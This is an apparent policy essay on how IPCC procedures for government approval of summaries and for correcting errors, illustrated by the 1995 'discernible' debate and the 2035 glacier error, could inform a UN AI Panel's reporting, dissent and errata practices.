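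When a panel estimates a quantity, publishing the range of individual estimates is better than taking a vote. If authors write down their estimates before discussing them, the panel only needs to publish what they wrote. The researchers who surveyed the 22 ice-sheet experts also gave more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. AI panels could similarly weight members by their accuracy on short-term forecasts, such as test scores six months ahead, though that skill may not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

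These methods work well together. The UN AI Panel could hold an anonymous vote on each main finding, print the totals, and give in one sentence the main reason for any disagreement involving more than a few members. Where a finding contains a number, it could publish each member's estimate, and it could let any member sign a longer note. For 20 main findings, this would add two or three pages to the report. The panel controls its own text, so it could start with its next annual report.

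## Getting governments to accept the summary

Most people read only the summary for policymakers in an IPCC report. Governments go through it line by line with the authors present, and the IPCC publishes it only once they agree. IPCC authors therefore have less control over this summary than the UN AI Panel has over its text. Many participants think this process is why governments take the reports seriously, but some authors have complained that governments removed their most useful findings.

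### From the first draft to the approval session

The IPCC's rules (2013) require three rounds of review. The first draft goes to outside experts, who normally have eight weeks to comment. The second draft and a first draft of the summary go to both experts and governments, and each government sends back one combined set of comments. The authors revise again, and governments then comment in writing on the summary alone. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses.

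Governments "approve" the summary, which means they have discussed and agreed every line. They "accept" the underlying report, which means only that they agree it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters, and the cover of each volume must state that governments did not approve it in detail.

After governments accept a chapter, its authors may change it only to make minor editorial corrections or to make it consistent with the approved summary. They must list the changes made for consistency in writing. This seems backwards, since a summary ought to follow the chapters. The changes should be small, because the authors are supposed to have checked the summary against the chapters already, but wording that diplomats helped to write can end up in the scientific text.

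### How a session works

An approval session usually lasts about a week. The co-chairs of the working group project the text on a screen and go through it one passage at a time. Authors explain the evidence, delegates ask for changes, and the passage is settled when nobody else asks to speak. If delegates can't agree, the chair can send the passage to a contact group, a side meeting co-chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. For smaller disputes, the chair may call a huddle, an informal talk at the back of the hall. Any wording that comes out of these meetings goes back to the full session.

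The authors judge whether new wording still matches the chapters. The written rules say only that governments should consult them. In practice, according to *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), governments cannot change a statement without the authors' consent unless they are willing to expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Authors can also threaten to leave. Some threatened to when governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report, and the philosopher John Broome, one of the report's authors, recalls that the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative".

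If no wording satisfies everyone, a footnote can record the differing views. But delegates dislike having their countries named in the summary and usually ask for their reservations to go in the minutes instead. Governments can also agree to drop the passage. Authors can therefore usually keep out a false sentence, but they have much less power to save a true one when a determined government objects and time is short.

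Few countries participate fully. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) finds that about 100 governments attend a typical session but only about 30 are core participants. In the sessions on the three main volumes of 2021 and 2022, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made more than half of the recorded interventions. Most countries send a single delegate, who cannot attend a contact group and the full session at the same time.

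### "Discernible" in 1995

In November 1995, delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid to approve the IPCC's summary of the physical science. Its most important sentence was about whether people were already changing the climate. According to John Houghton, who co-chaired the meeting, the draft read "The balance of evidence suggests human influence on global climate." Saudi Arabia argued that "balance of evidence" was far too strong. Delegates spent more than an hour on alternatives before agreeing on "a discernible human influence". The room applauded when a British delegate suggested "discernible" in place of "appreciable".

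"Appreciable" would have suggested that the influence was large, whereas "discernible" means only that scientists can detect it. The weaker claim was probably more accurate given the evidence at the time.

A second sentence began with "More convincing evidence". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted "Some preliminary evidence", which had some support because the draft chapter had used the word "preliminary". After an hour and a half, the meeting settled on "More convincing recent evidence", with a footnote recording the two countries' dissent. They later asked for the footnote to be withdrawn.

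Participants disagree about which side got its way. Houghton thought the final text was clearer and more accurate than the draft. Kevin Trenberth, a lead author, wrote in *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final (Fifth) Plenary* that Houghton had panicked and accepted Saudi wording throughout the last few hours. Trenberth also complained that even with countries 93 to 2 in favour of a phrase, the meeting kept looking for one that would satisfy everybody. The interpreters left at about 8 p.m., and only about 30% of the countries were still there when the meeting ended after midnight.

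The historian Spencer Weart describes "balance of evidence" as a concession to the Saudis, in an account published by NCSE, an American science education group. Houghton says the phrase was already in the draft. Neither Houghton nor Trenberth is a neutral witness, since Houghton was defending his own chairmanship and Trenberth was annoyed that the meeting had ignored his suggestions. But judging by the draft Houghton quotes, the objectors seem to have gained little on the main sentence, though they may have gained more elsewhere.

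### The attack on Santer's chapter

The evidence for a human influence was in Chapter 8, whose lead author was the climate scientist Benjamin Santer. Before the meeting, the United States and other governments had pointed out that the chapter's opening summary did not quite match the conclusions at the end. Participants at the meeting asked for revisions, and Santer made them in December, after the working group had accepted the chapter. He also removed a concluding summary, because no other chapter had one.

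In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, who had not been in Madrid, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never seen a more disturbing "corruption of the peer-review process". He quoted deleted sentences that had expressed doubts about human influence on the climate. The Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby group, had already made similar accusations.

Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, concluded that Santer had broken no rule, because the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after acceptance. They also noted that no government had supported Seitz's complaint. Schneider had signed a letter defending Santer and was hardly impartial, but he and Edwards acknowledged that the IPCC was at fault for never having defined when a chapter became final. The journal *Nature* called the lobby group's analysis politically motivated and largely false,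 but said the revisions might have subtly favoured the report's broad conclusions.

Under the IPCC's current rules, Santer would have had to give governments a written list of his changes, which would have made it much harder to accuse him of making them secretly. The rules might also have prevented some of the changes, since removing a section to match the format of other chapters doesn't seem to make a chapter more consistent with the summary.

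### The missing figures of 2014

In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the summary on ways to limit climate change, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The draft charted emissions from countries grouped as high, upper middle, lower middle or low income. Much of the recent growth in emissions had come from China and other large developing economies.

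UN climate talks sorted countries into only two groups, developed and developing, and under the Kyoto Protocol the developed countries had taken the lead in cutting emissions. Governments were already negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and a new way of grouping countries could have supported new demands on some of them. A contact group met over three days without agreeing. Governments then deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs, by Hughes's count. Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report* reported Broome's statement that a coalition led by Saudi Arabia had insisted on the deletions in the early hours of the last day.

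The objectors had a reasonable point about the selection of data. China complained in its written comments that the draft emphasised the years from 2000 to 2010 and neglected emissions per person and totals over longer periods. Another comment, in line with the developed countries' position, cited research attributing 48% of emissions from 1850 to 2010 to developing countries. These figures could all be accurate and still favour different countries, because a chart of recent growth draws attention to China and one of past emissions per person to Europe and the United States. The summary could have included both charts, but governments could not agree on how.

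The information remained in the full report, as the Center for American Progress pointed out. But a minister who read only the summary would not have learned which groups of countries were responsible for the rise in emissions.

Governments also removed much of the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist responsible for the section, protested to the co-chairs in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken*. The co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014) that he had raised "relevant and important questions". Stavins explained in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that governments had found the deleted text inconsistent with their positions in the climate talks but had not questioned its scientific validity. He later told a reporter that he had agreed to the cuts because refusing would have "brought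 down the house of cards", according to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site.

### "Unabated" in 2022

By the time governments approved the next mitigation summary in 2022, the IPCC had called human influence on the climate unequivocal, and Saudi Arabia had moved on to the wording about fossil fuels. Hughes found seven recorded occasions in that session when its delegates asked to add "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions. Unabated fossil fuels are those used without capturing most of the resulting greenhouse gases.

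The word "unabated" can change what a sentence implies. "The world must use less coal" would mean closing mines and power stations, while "the world must use less unabated coal" would allow a country to burn as much coal as it liked if it captured most of the emissions. The second sentence may be more accurate if the underlying studies assume a lot of carbon capture, but repeating "unabated" throughout a summary may give carbon capture more prominence than the evidence justifies. The approved summary does define the word in a footnote, giving the example of a power station that captures 90% or more of its carbon dioxide.

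According to Hughes in *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC*, this session ran two days over and became known as the longest in the IPCC's history. The summary grew from 31 pages to 53. Hughes suspects that some governments may have wanted a longer document because fewer people would read it or quote from it. This is possible, but the summary would also have grown if many governments had each added the findings they cared about.

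### Studies of drafts and approved summaries

The most thorough comparison of drafts with approved summaries is *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016). It covers all eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments, published between 2007 and 2014. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%, between the draft that governments reviewed and the final version.

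Politically sensitive passages from the fifth assessment mostly grew even more, but a few shrank sharply or disappeared.

| Subject | Words in draft | Words in approved summary |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent pause in warming after 1998 | 54 | 128 |
| Total emissions and temperature targets | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic damage | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions | 677 | 233 |
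| Box on dangerous climate change, synthesis report | 156 | 0 |

Governments approved a similar box on dangerous climate change in the summary on impacts, and it grew by a third. So the subject alone did not determine what stayed in. Mach and colleagues think that the mood of a session and the way its chairs manage it also matter. The two summaries with the most deletions came out of unusually tense sessions. Governments and authors removed 33 and 47 words from them for every 100 they added, compared with 7 to 17 in the other six.

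The researchers classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts. The authors made 598 of them before the session in response to governments' written comments, mostly to improve clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The 288 changes made during the session were more often meant to add examples, make the text more useful to policymakers or adjust its emphasis.

This is good evidence that most editing is ordinary and useful, but it comes from insiders. One of the researchers, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group that wrote the summary on impacts, and the team itself judged the purpose of each change. None of the team's 11 categories covered changes that served a government's interests. A delegate who wanted to weaken a finding would probably have said the change was for balance or clarity.

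The study also measured length, purpose and readability, which cannot show whether an approved sentence is less accurate than its draft. To check that, a reviewer would have to compare each approved sentence with the draft and the chapter it summarizes, without knowing which government requested the change.

### Deletion, vagueness and distortion

Critics often say that governments "water down" the summaries, but this can mean three different things.

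Deletion is the easiest change to prove, because anyone with the draft can see what was removed. Examples include the figures on income groups and most of Stavins's section. Deletion can leave ministers without a finding they need, although it does not make the remaining sentences false, and researchers can still find the evidence in the chapters.

Vague wording is harder to detect. In Madrid, Trenberth proposed a heading that described aerosols, tiny particles from pollution, as tending "to mask global warming", but the meeting chose "tend to produce negative radiative forcings". Both mean that the particles have a cooling effect, but a minister would learn only from Trenberth's version that cleaner air could reveal more warming. Field said that some approved statements had become "like Christmas trees with 57 different qualifying statements".

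The authors' power to refuse wording should prevent distorted sentences, meaning ones that the chapters do not support, and it sometimes clearly works. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening the finding that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but the IPCC kept the phrase.

More serious accusations have followed. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests 'Watered Down' the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* cites reports that in March 2023, countries that produce fossil fuels and meat got changes into the synthesis summary that directly contradicted scientific evidence. IISD, a research institute whose reporters attend the sessions, noted that no single delegation had dominated that session. The accusation could still be true, since several delegations could have pushed in the same direction. To prove distortion, critics would need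 to compare each disputed sentence with the chapter it is said to contradict. The best-documented cases so far are of text being deleted or made vague.

Field has also said that the summaries were completely consistent with the science. He may be right about every sentence in them, but a summary can still mislead by what it omits.

### What approval achieves and what it costs

Soon after the Berlin session, three IPCC authors defended government approval of the summary in *Political implications of data presentation* (Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, 2014). They argued that approval gives governments some ownership of the summary, and that shielding authors from governments would probably make the summary less relevant to policy. Negotiators cannot easily dismiss a finding that their own government approved. Campaigners have also begun to cite the summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate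 policy.

The approval process also trains officials. To change a sentence, a delegate needs an argument based on the report or the rules, so well-prepared governments consult experts across their ministries before a session. Small countries can benefit too. In the 2021 and 2022 sessions, Caribbean states often spoke in support of the authors, especially on the risks of exceeding 1.5°C of warming.

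These benefits are uneven. In an IPCC survey, about 32% of the developing and transition countries that responded had not carried out a government review of any report from the previous two cycles, compared with about 13% of developed countries. The real gap is probably wider, because only 19 developing and transition countries responded.

Approval does not bind a government that changes its mind. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the special report on 1.5°C of warming, but stated on the record that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in stopping the UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report.

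The drawbacks of government approval are greatest for findings about which countries are responsible for a problem or whether an agreement has worked. Governments have the strongest reasons to object to such findings, and requiring consensus gives each of them leverage. Authors may also leave out sentences they expect governments to reject, and comparing the draft with the final version would not reveal these omissions. The advantages of approval probably outweigh the drawbacks for findings about the physical climate, but the 2014 session suggests the opposite for findings that compare countries' conduct.

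### Which governments backed the AI reports

Governments do not approve the text of the AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries that nominated advisers, including China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, whose Commerce Department had appeared in the 2025 edition. Yoshua Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. They did not say publicly whether they objected to its contents. The United States had left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, so it may simply have been withdrawing from international commitments.

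The 29 countries supported the report's development but did not endorse its findings. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent their views. Britain and India went further by each having a minister write a foreword. India's minister used his to connect AI safety with fair access to data and computing power. A foreword is a sensible place for this, since a government can state its priorities under its own name without changing the findings.

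Under the IPCC's rules, an American refusal to agree could have delayed the summary or forced the authors to cut it. Here the refusal deprived the report of a valuable supporter but gave the United States no power over the text. The loss still matters because many of the companies that would have to act on the findings are American.

Governments do not approve the UN AI Panel's reports either. They had a chance to use its first report at the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Dialogue as the first international AI forum where all 193 UN member states met on equal terms alongside companies and researchers. No public account appears to show which findings governments used there, or whether any government changed its position because of them.

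This would have been difficult because delegations had only two full working days between publication and the meeting, whereas the IPCC sends governments the final draft of a synthesis report eight weeks before the approval session. At the next Dialogue, the organisers could ask each delegation which findings it accepts, which it disputes and why. The answers would give at least some evidence of whether a report can influence governments that had no part in approving it.

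### Comments without a veto

The IPCC already has a procedure that lets governments comment on a document without requiring their approval. It uses this procedure for Technical Papers, which apply material from its existing reports to a particular topic. Governments and experts comment on a draft, then governments comment again on a revised version, with at least four weeks for each round. The authors finish the paper in consultation with the IPCC's Bureau, and a footnote can record any differing view that the paper doesn't adequately reflect.

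The UN AI Panel could follow this procedure for its annual report. Authors of the IPCC's 2014 summary on impacts made about two thirds of all changes before the approval session. If the panel's authors responded to comments in the same way, it could get much of the benefit of government review without a session. However, governments may have written careful comments, and authors may have taken them seriously, because both knew they would meet in the session. Without one, the panel would need another incentive, such as publishing every comment with the authors' reply so that governments could see whether the authors had ignored theirs.

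### Supermajority votes

A supermajority vote would have ended the Madrid arguments quickly, since 93 of the 95 countries were on the same side. But if governments had voted in Berlin on how to describe responsibility for emissions, developing countries might have had enough votes to impose their own wording on the authors. The Oxford proposal for an AI panel carries the same risk, because two thirds of a council could rewrite the experts' text.

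A safer rule would keep any sentence that the authors support unless two thirds of governments vote to delete it, and would not allow votes on new wording. With 107 governments in Berlin, a coalition would have needed 72 votes to remove the figures on income groups. The two thirds should be measured against all governments registered for the session, including those that have gone home. Otherwise, if only 29 of Madrid's 96 countries were still in the room after midnight, 20 of them could have deleted a sentence.

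Governments that lose a vote are less likely to feel bound by the result. This would matter less for the UN AI Panel than for the IPCC, because governments have not approved the panel's text.

### Published objections

Governments could also record their objections without the power to block anything, as Ireland's representative did in the interim AI Safety Report. This could discourage weak objections, because delegates dislike seeing their countries named. In 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait argued over one phrase for more than an hour but did not want a lasting footnote about it.

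The panel could make objections useful by requiring each government to identify the sentence it disputes and cite its evidence, and by printing the authors' reply beside the objection. Readers could then tell a scientific objection from a political one. This would do little to restrain a government proud of its opposition. The American statement of 2018 was a general disclaimer, and the officials who asked for it wanted people to know that their country did not endorse the whole summary.

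## Correcting errors and keeping public trust

The chapters of an IPCC report don't get the line-by-line scrutiny that governments give the summary. In 2007 one chapter stated that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. This was badly wrong, and more than two and a half years passed before the mistake became widely known.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The claim appeared in the Asia chapter of the IPCC's volume on impacts. The chapter said the likelihood of the glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was very high if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence said their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year, leaving a fifth of it. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF.

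WWF attributed the date to an international commission on snow and ice, but according to The Independent, the commission's reports had never contained it. The date came from a 1999 *New Scientist* article. The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035?* reported that the article credited the date to the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain, who denies giving one. The Conversation's *Two thirds of glacier ice in the Himalayas will be lost* traces the date to another scientist's projection that glaciers worldwide would shrink by 80% by 2350. The IPCC's figures fit this explanation, since a fall from 500,000 to 100,000 is also 80%.

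The Austrian glaciologist Georg Kaser said the Himalayan glaciers would have to melt 20 times faster to be gone by 2035 (Hood, 2010, *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast*). That would take at least 12°C of warming.

### How the claim passed review

The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by an organisation of the world's science academies, reconstructs what happened from the IPCC's records. Six experts commented on this part of the first draft, and none criticised it. On the second draft, David Saltz of Ben-Gurion University pointed out the contradiction: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors wrote in their notes, "Missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University objected that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing, and named papers to consult. The authors noted that they could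 not get the papers.

A member of the IPCC's own support staff complained that the whole section had only one reference, and the authors replied that they had added more. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, found that the WWF report was in neither of the drafts that reviewers saw, so the authors may have added it in response to the complaint. If so, the review made the claim look better supported without getting anyone to check it.

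India's government had more success with its comments on the draft summary for policymakers. It called the claim "a very drastic conclusion" and asked for it to be referenced or deleted. The authors cut the claim from the summary but left it in the chapter.

Kaser says he also warned colleagues in late 2006, months before publication. He blames the chapter's authors, who in his view knew about water or plants but not about ice, and his fellow glaciologists, who were busy with the volume on physical science. He told MIT Technology Review (*Climate change authority admits mistake*, 2010) that the claim would not have been published if just one glaciologist had read the Asia chapter carefully. The way the IPCC chose authors made such an error more likely, since in five of the seven regional chapters at most one contributing author came from outside the region.

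The IPCC's rules already required authors to check the quality of unpublished or unreviewed sources and to label them in the reference list. The authors did not follow those rules, and the review editors, whose job was to see that authors dealt with comments properly, did not enforce them.

### The IPCC's first response

According to AFP (2010), the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, told reporters on 19 January 2010 that the evidence for climate change stood even if "we slipped up on one number". He was right about the evidence, but an engineer planning a reservoir in northern India needs that number to be correct.

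The next day, the IPCC (2010) issued a statement. In its first paragraphs, the IPCC defended a different passage, from the synthesis report. It then conceded that the chapter "refers to poorly substantiated estimates" and expressed regret that the authors had not applied its standards properly. It did not say that the date was wrong or promise a correction. According to the InterAcademy Council, the statement came more than a month after the error had become widely known. The IPCC's leaders explained that their main communications post was vacant, and that the teams behind the 2007 report had disbanded and the secretariat no longer had a working relationship with them.

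### The East Anglia emails

The IPCC was already under attack when the glacier story broke. In November 2009, shortly before the UN climate conference in Copenhagen, someone had released more than 1,000 emails from the University of East Anglia in England, whose Climatic Research Unit compiles global temperature records. Critics said the emails showed scientists twisting data to exaggerate warming.

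In March 2010 a British parliamentary committee called the unit's science "untarnished" but criticised the university for failing to tackle a "culture of withholding information", according to Physics Today's *UK parliament confirms climate science, deplores secrecy* (2010). In July a review the university had commissioned from Muir Russell, a retired civil servant, found that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt. According to The Independent's *'Conspiracy theories finally laid to rest' by report*, the review found no evidence of behaviour that might undermine the IPCC's conclusions, but criticised the scientists and the university for not embracing the spirit of Britain's freedom of information law.

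Andrew Montford, writing for a sceptic campaign group in *Climategate Inquiries*, argued that the investigations were hurried and not independent enough. The university had set up two of the three, and the unit under investigation could suggest which of its papers one of them should read. These complaints about the university's inquiries are reasonable, but they don't apply to the parliamentary committee, which the university did not appoint and which also found the science sound. The committee looked at the matter again in January 2011 and decided it was time to move on, and by then the university was building a public catalogue of its temperature data (Carbon Brief, *'Time to move on'*, 2011).

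The glacier error and the emails were separate problems, though people often mention them together because they came within two months of each other and some of the scientists in the emails had written for the IPCC. The glacier claim was a false statement in the Asia chapter of an IPCC report, and the IPCC was to blame for it. The emails were private messages at the University of East Anglia, and the inquiries rejected the charge of dishonesty but upheld the charge of secrecy. Those findings do not excuse the glacier claim, which was careless but is no evidence that anyone falsified temperatures. An erratum would have fixed the glacier paragraph, whereas the university had to open up its data.

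### What the InterAcademy Council recommended

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council to review the IPCC's procedures. A committee of 12 under Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton University, had about four months to do it. More than 400 people gave evidence. The review cost $950,000 under a contract with the UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two founders, so it was not entirely independent of the IPCC.

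The committee found the IPCC successful overall but thought its management had hardly changed since 1988. Governments made the major decisions once a year, and nobody had the authority to act in between, for example to correct an error. The IPCC also had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors. Critics had raised concerns about Pachauri's work advising energy companies, but the committee did not investigate them.

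The committee found that the impacts volume had stated high confidence in findings with little evidence behind them. Some findings were so vague that nobody could have refuted them, which made it easy to be confident.

The IPCC had finished its response by June 2012. It had made most of the decisions at the meeting covered in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011).

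| Subject | Recommendation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Executive committee | About 12 members, three of them independent of the IPCC | Created, with the IPCC's own leaders as members |
| Head of the secretariat | A senior scientist, elected for one assessment | Rejected as unsuited to the UN; the post stays an appointed one |
| Terms of office | One assessment for the chair and co-chairs | Adopted for future terms, with exceptions possible |
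| Conflicts of interest | A rigorous policy for leaders, authors, review editors and staff | Adopted |
| Review editors | Use their full authority and list the most important comments for authors to answer | Further guidance on their role |
| Unpublished sources | Stricter rules, and labels in the report | Stricter rules, no labels |
| Uncertainty | All working groups to rate evidence and agreement | Adopted in common guidance |

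The IPCC (2012) said that it had adopted most of the recommendations, which is true by number. But it rejected the two that would have opened it most to outside scrutiny, which were to add independent members to the committee and to label weak sources. Governments can invite other people to the committee, but the members who met in June 2025 all held IPCC posts, according to the IPCC's list (2025).

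The conflict of interest policy was awkward to negotiate. The British delegation remarked on the irony that some people in the room would be subject to it. Delegates argued at length over whether authors must disclose the finances of a spouse, a relative or anyone with whom they had a "personal relationship". They settled on people with a "relevant shared interest".

Labels might not have stopped the glacier claim, since the old rules required them and authors mostly didn't comply. Stronger review editors would probably have helped more. The drafts of the 2007 report drew 90,000 comments, so a remark like Saltz's was easy to overlook. A short list of comments that authors had to answer in detail might have prevented that.

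### What polls can say about trust

The InterAcademy Council mentions polls in which public confidence in climate science had fallen in the United States and Britain by 2010. It concludes that the IPCC's poor communication had "contributed to a decline in public trust", but it doesn't break the poll results down by political group or distinguish the IPCC from climate scientists in general.

That may be true, but a fall in the polls can't establish it. The emails, the disappointing Copenhagen conference and the glacier story all came between November 2009 and January 2010, so polls from before and after would show only the combined effect of all three and anything else that changed people's opinions in that time. Someone who lost confidence in climate science may also never have heard of the IPCC.

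Comparing countries would help show how much the glacier error reduced confidence in the IPCC. As an invented example, suppose confidence fell from 60% to 50% in a country where newspapers covered the error heavily, and from 60% to 56% in one where they hardly mentioned it. If the countries were otherwise alike, the error might account for six of the ten points. Surveying the same people repeatedly would be better, because it would show whether the fall came from people who had trusted the IPCC or from people who already disliked climate policy. Only those who had trusted the IPCC are likely to care whether it corrects its mistakes quickly.

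So the evidence here is not a good basis for predicting how much trust an AI panel would lose after an error. The better reason to correct errors is that people use the findings.

### The IPCC's error protocol

The IPCC adopted a procedure for handling errors in May 2011, although the InterAcademy Council had not explicitly recommended one. According to the IPCC's *Errata* page, anyone can report a suspected error by email, giving their name, organisation and country, and the page and line where the error appears.

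Under the IPCC (2011) protocol for correcting errors, the co-chairs and Bureau members of the relevant working group first decide whether to act, and then consult the chapter's authors. If the authors agree that they made a mistake, they draft a correction for the Bureau to approve. If they don't, a small review group examines the text. If necessary, a committee of at least three experts who worked on neither the old report nor the current one then examines it too. If there is still no agreement, the IPCC posts a "Contested Erratum" to tell readers that someone has raised a problem and it remains unresolved.

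The protocol covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had. Nobody can use it to add later research or to reopen a question of interpretation. Before posting a correction to a chapter, the co-chairs must check whether it affects the summary or the synthesis report. This mattered for the glacier claim because the volume's technical summary had repeated part of it.

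Corrections have since become fairly ordinary. *UN panel issues corrections for climate report* (2013) describes how the IPCC issued six corrections in November 2013 to a summary it had released that September, after its own authors found the errors.

The procedure is slow when authors disagree. The IPCC has two months to appoint the review group, and the group has two months to answer. The same two periods then apply to the expert committee. That adds up to eight months, not counting the steps that have no deadline. In a 2010 draft, which the IPCC (2018) has posted online, the final steps took two weeks or a month.

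The IPCC also has no deadline for first deciding whether a claim deserves action, the step at which it hesitated in January 2010. It tracks claims on a protected website, so readers can't find out that a sentence is in dispute until the case is over. Governments could change this when they next review the IPCC's rules. They are meant to do so every five years, but in March 2026 they postponed the review to a later session (EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* (2026)).

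### Developers' claims as unpublished sources

An AI assessment is most likely to repeat the glacier mistake when it relies on a developer's account of its own tests. The account may be accurate, but often no outsider has seen the questions, the failed attempts or the exact version of the system. It can also gain authority as others repeat it, as the 2035 date did. For example, an assessment might cite a think tank that cites a company's blog post mentioning an internal result.

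Leaving out these claims would be a mistake. The InterAcademy Council considered and rejected a ban on unreviewed sources, because the IPCC would have lost useful material from farmers' cooperatives, the World Bank and the energy industry. In the IPCC's 2001 report, peer-reviewed articles made up 84% of the references on physical science but only 36% of those on cutting emissions. AI assessors have even less choice about using unreviewed sources, because companies hold so much of the evidence.

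The AI Safety Report, which may also use unreviewed work, selects sources by originality, impact and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views, as Bommasani notes. Openness is a good criterion, and many company claims would not easily meet it. But none of the criteria covers who did the measuring. A company can publish a well-written paper, even a peer-reviewed one, about a test that only it can run.

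Labels in AI assessments should therefore show how independently a result was tested, not whether it was published. "Measured by the developer only" would give a minister more information than "not peer reviewed". Other labels could mark results that outsiders have checked against the raw records, and results that they have reproduced. It is usually much easier to identify who ran a test than to decide whether a report counts as peer reviewed. That decision was one difficulty when the IPCC's members rejected labels in 2011, because reports from bodies like the International Energy Agency fall somewhere between reviewed and unreviewed work.

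Authors should also trace each important claim to the original measurement and keep a copy of the source, since companies can edit their web pages. The IPCC already made its authors supply copies of unreviewed sources so that reviewers could ask for them. John Cogley, a glaciologist who helped expose the 2035 date, wanted reviewers to have easy access to every source, because anyone who opened the WWF report would have seen that it relied on a magazine.

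### An error procedure for AI assessments

*Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025), a paper on plans for a scientific panel on drug-resistant infections, lists the error protocol among the IPCC's ways of managing political pressure. A fixed procedure helps because the panel can treat a complaint from a hostile lobby group the same way it treats one from a friendly professor. The UN AI Panel would have to write its own protocol, as with the rest of its rules.

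Anyone should be able to file a claim of error, as at the IPCC. An AI panel has a particular reason to protect claimants' names, because the person most likely to know that a company's figure is wrong may work for that company. Claimants could identify themselves to the secretariat and stay anonymous in public.

The deadlines have to be much shorter than the IPCC's, because eight months is two thirds of the time between the UN AI Panel's annual reports. The panel could acknowledge a claim within three working days, say within two weeks whether it merited investigation, and settle most cases within a month. Outside experts could decide disputed cases, which might take two months. Choosing those experts would take some care, because the UN AI Panel and the AI Safety Report share several members.

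A public log should list every open claim of error, with the disputed sentence, the evidence against it and the date. Such a log would have spared the IPCC some embarrassment in 2010, because the panel could have marked the 2035 date as "under review" on the first day without admitting anything. Campaigners or companies might try to flood the log. The panel could limit this by requiring evidence for every claim and opening only one entry per sentence, however many people complained about it.

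The panel would also need to number each version of a report, keep the old ones online and list the changes. This matters especially when it publishes an unedited version first, as it did with its September brief on OpenAI's agents, because officials may already have quoted a sentence that the final version changes.

When authors correct a finding, they should also update every finding that depends on it. Suppose an assessment reports that a system completes 60% of a set of fraud tasks, uses that figure to estimate that losses will rise by $30 million a year, and recommends in its summary that banks prepare for a sharp increase. If the true figure is 20%, correcting only that figure leaves the loss estimate and the recommendation based on the error. Authors could prevent this by listing the results that each main finding relies on. They would have to do most of that work anyway to provide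 the "traceable account" that IPCC authors are supposed to give.

The IPCC does not let anyone use its error protocol for new information, a rule that would not suit AI. The 2026 AI Safety Report's statement that current systems could not cause a loss of control might have been right in February and wrong by the autumn. Calling it an error would be unfair to the writers, but leaving it unmarked could mislead readers. An AI panel should have a separate notice for findings that have become outdated, giving the date from which readers should stop relying on them.

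The UN AI Panel's July report describes the same productivity figure in two different ways. One of the descriptions must be wrong, and someone with the original survey could probably work out which in an afternoon, so this would be a good case for the ordinary correction procedure.

### Does the UN's definition hide AI's makers?

Some complaints about a report concern its definitions rather than errors. Two weeks after the July report came out, the writer Eryk Salvaggio objected to its definition of AI. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares four definitions. In 2019 the OECD described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, but it dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the word "designed" in 2024. The UN AI Panel's definition mentions neither objectives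 nor anyone who sets them. It describes "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", which learn from "experience represented by data".

Salvaggio argues that governments that adopt this wording will find it harder to hold companies responsible, because it makes the systems seem to come from nowhere. He connects the wording to Bengio's warnings about AI that acts in ways its designers did not expect, and thinks such warnings are free advertising for the industry.

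Salvaggio is right about the wording, and "experience" is an odd name for a collection of text and images that a company chose. His prediction about policy is less convincing. The EU's definition does not mention human-defined objectives either, yet the AI Act imposes duties and fines on the companies that supply AI. Laws usually assign responsibility in clauses separate from their definitions. Salvaggio quotes a passage in which the panel blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions", and in September the panel criticised people's choices of security practices and training methods that were behind the OpenAI break-in. As for the advertising, a warning can be correct even if it helps a company's sales.

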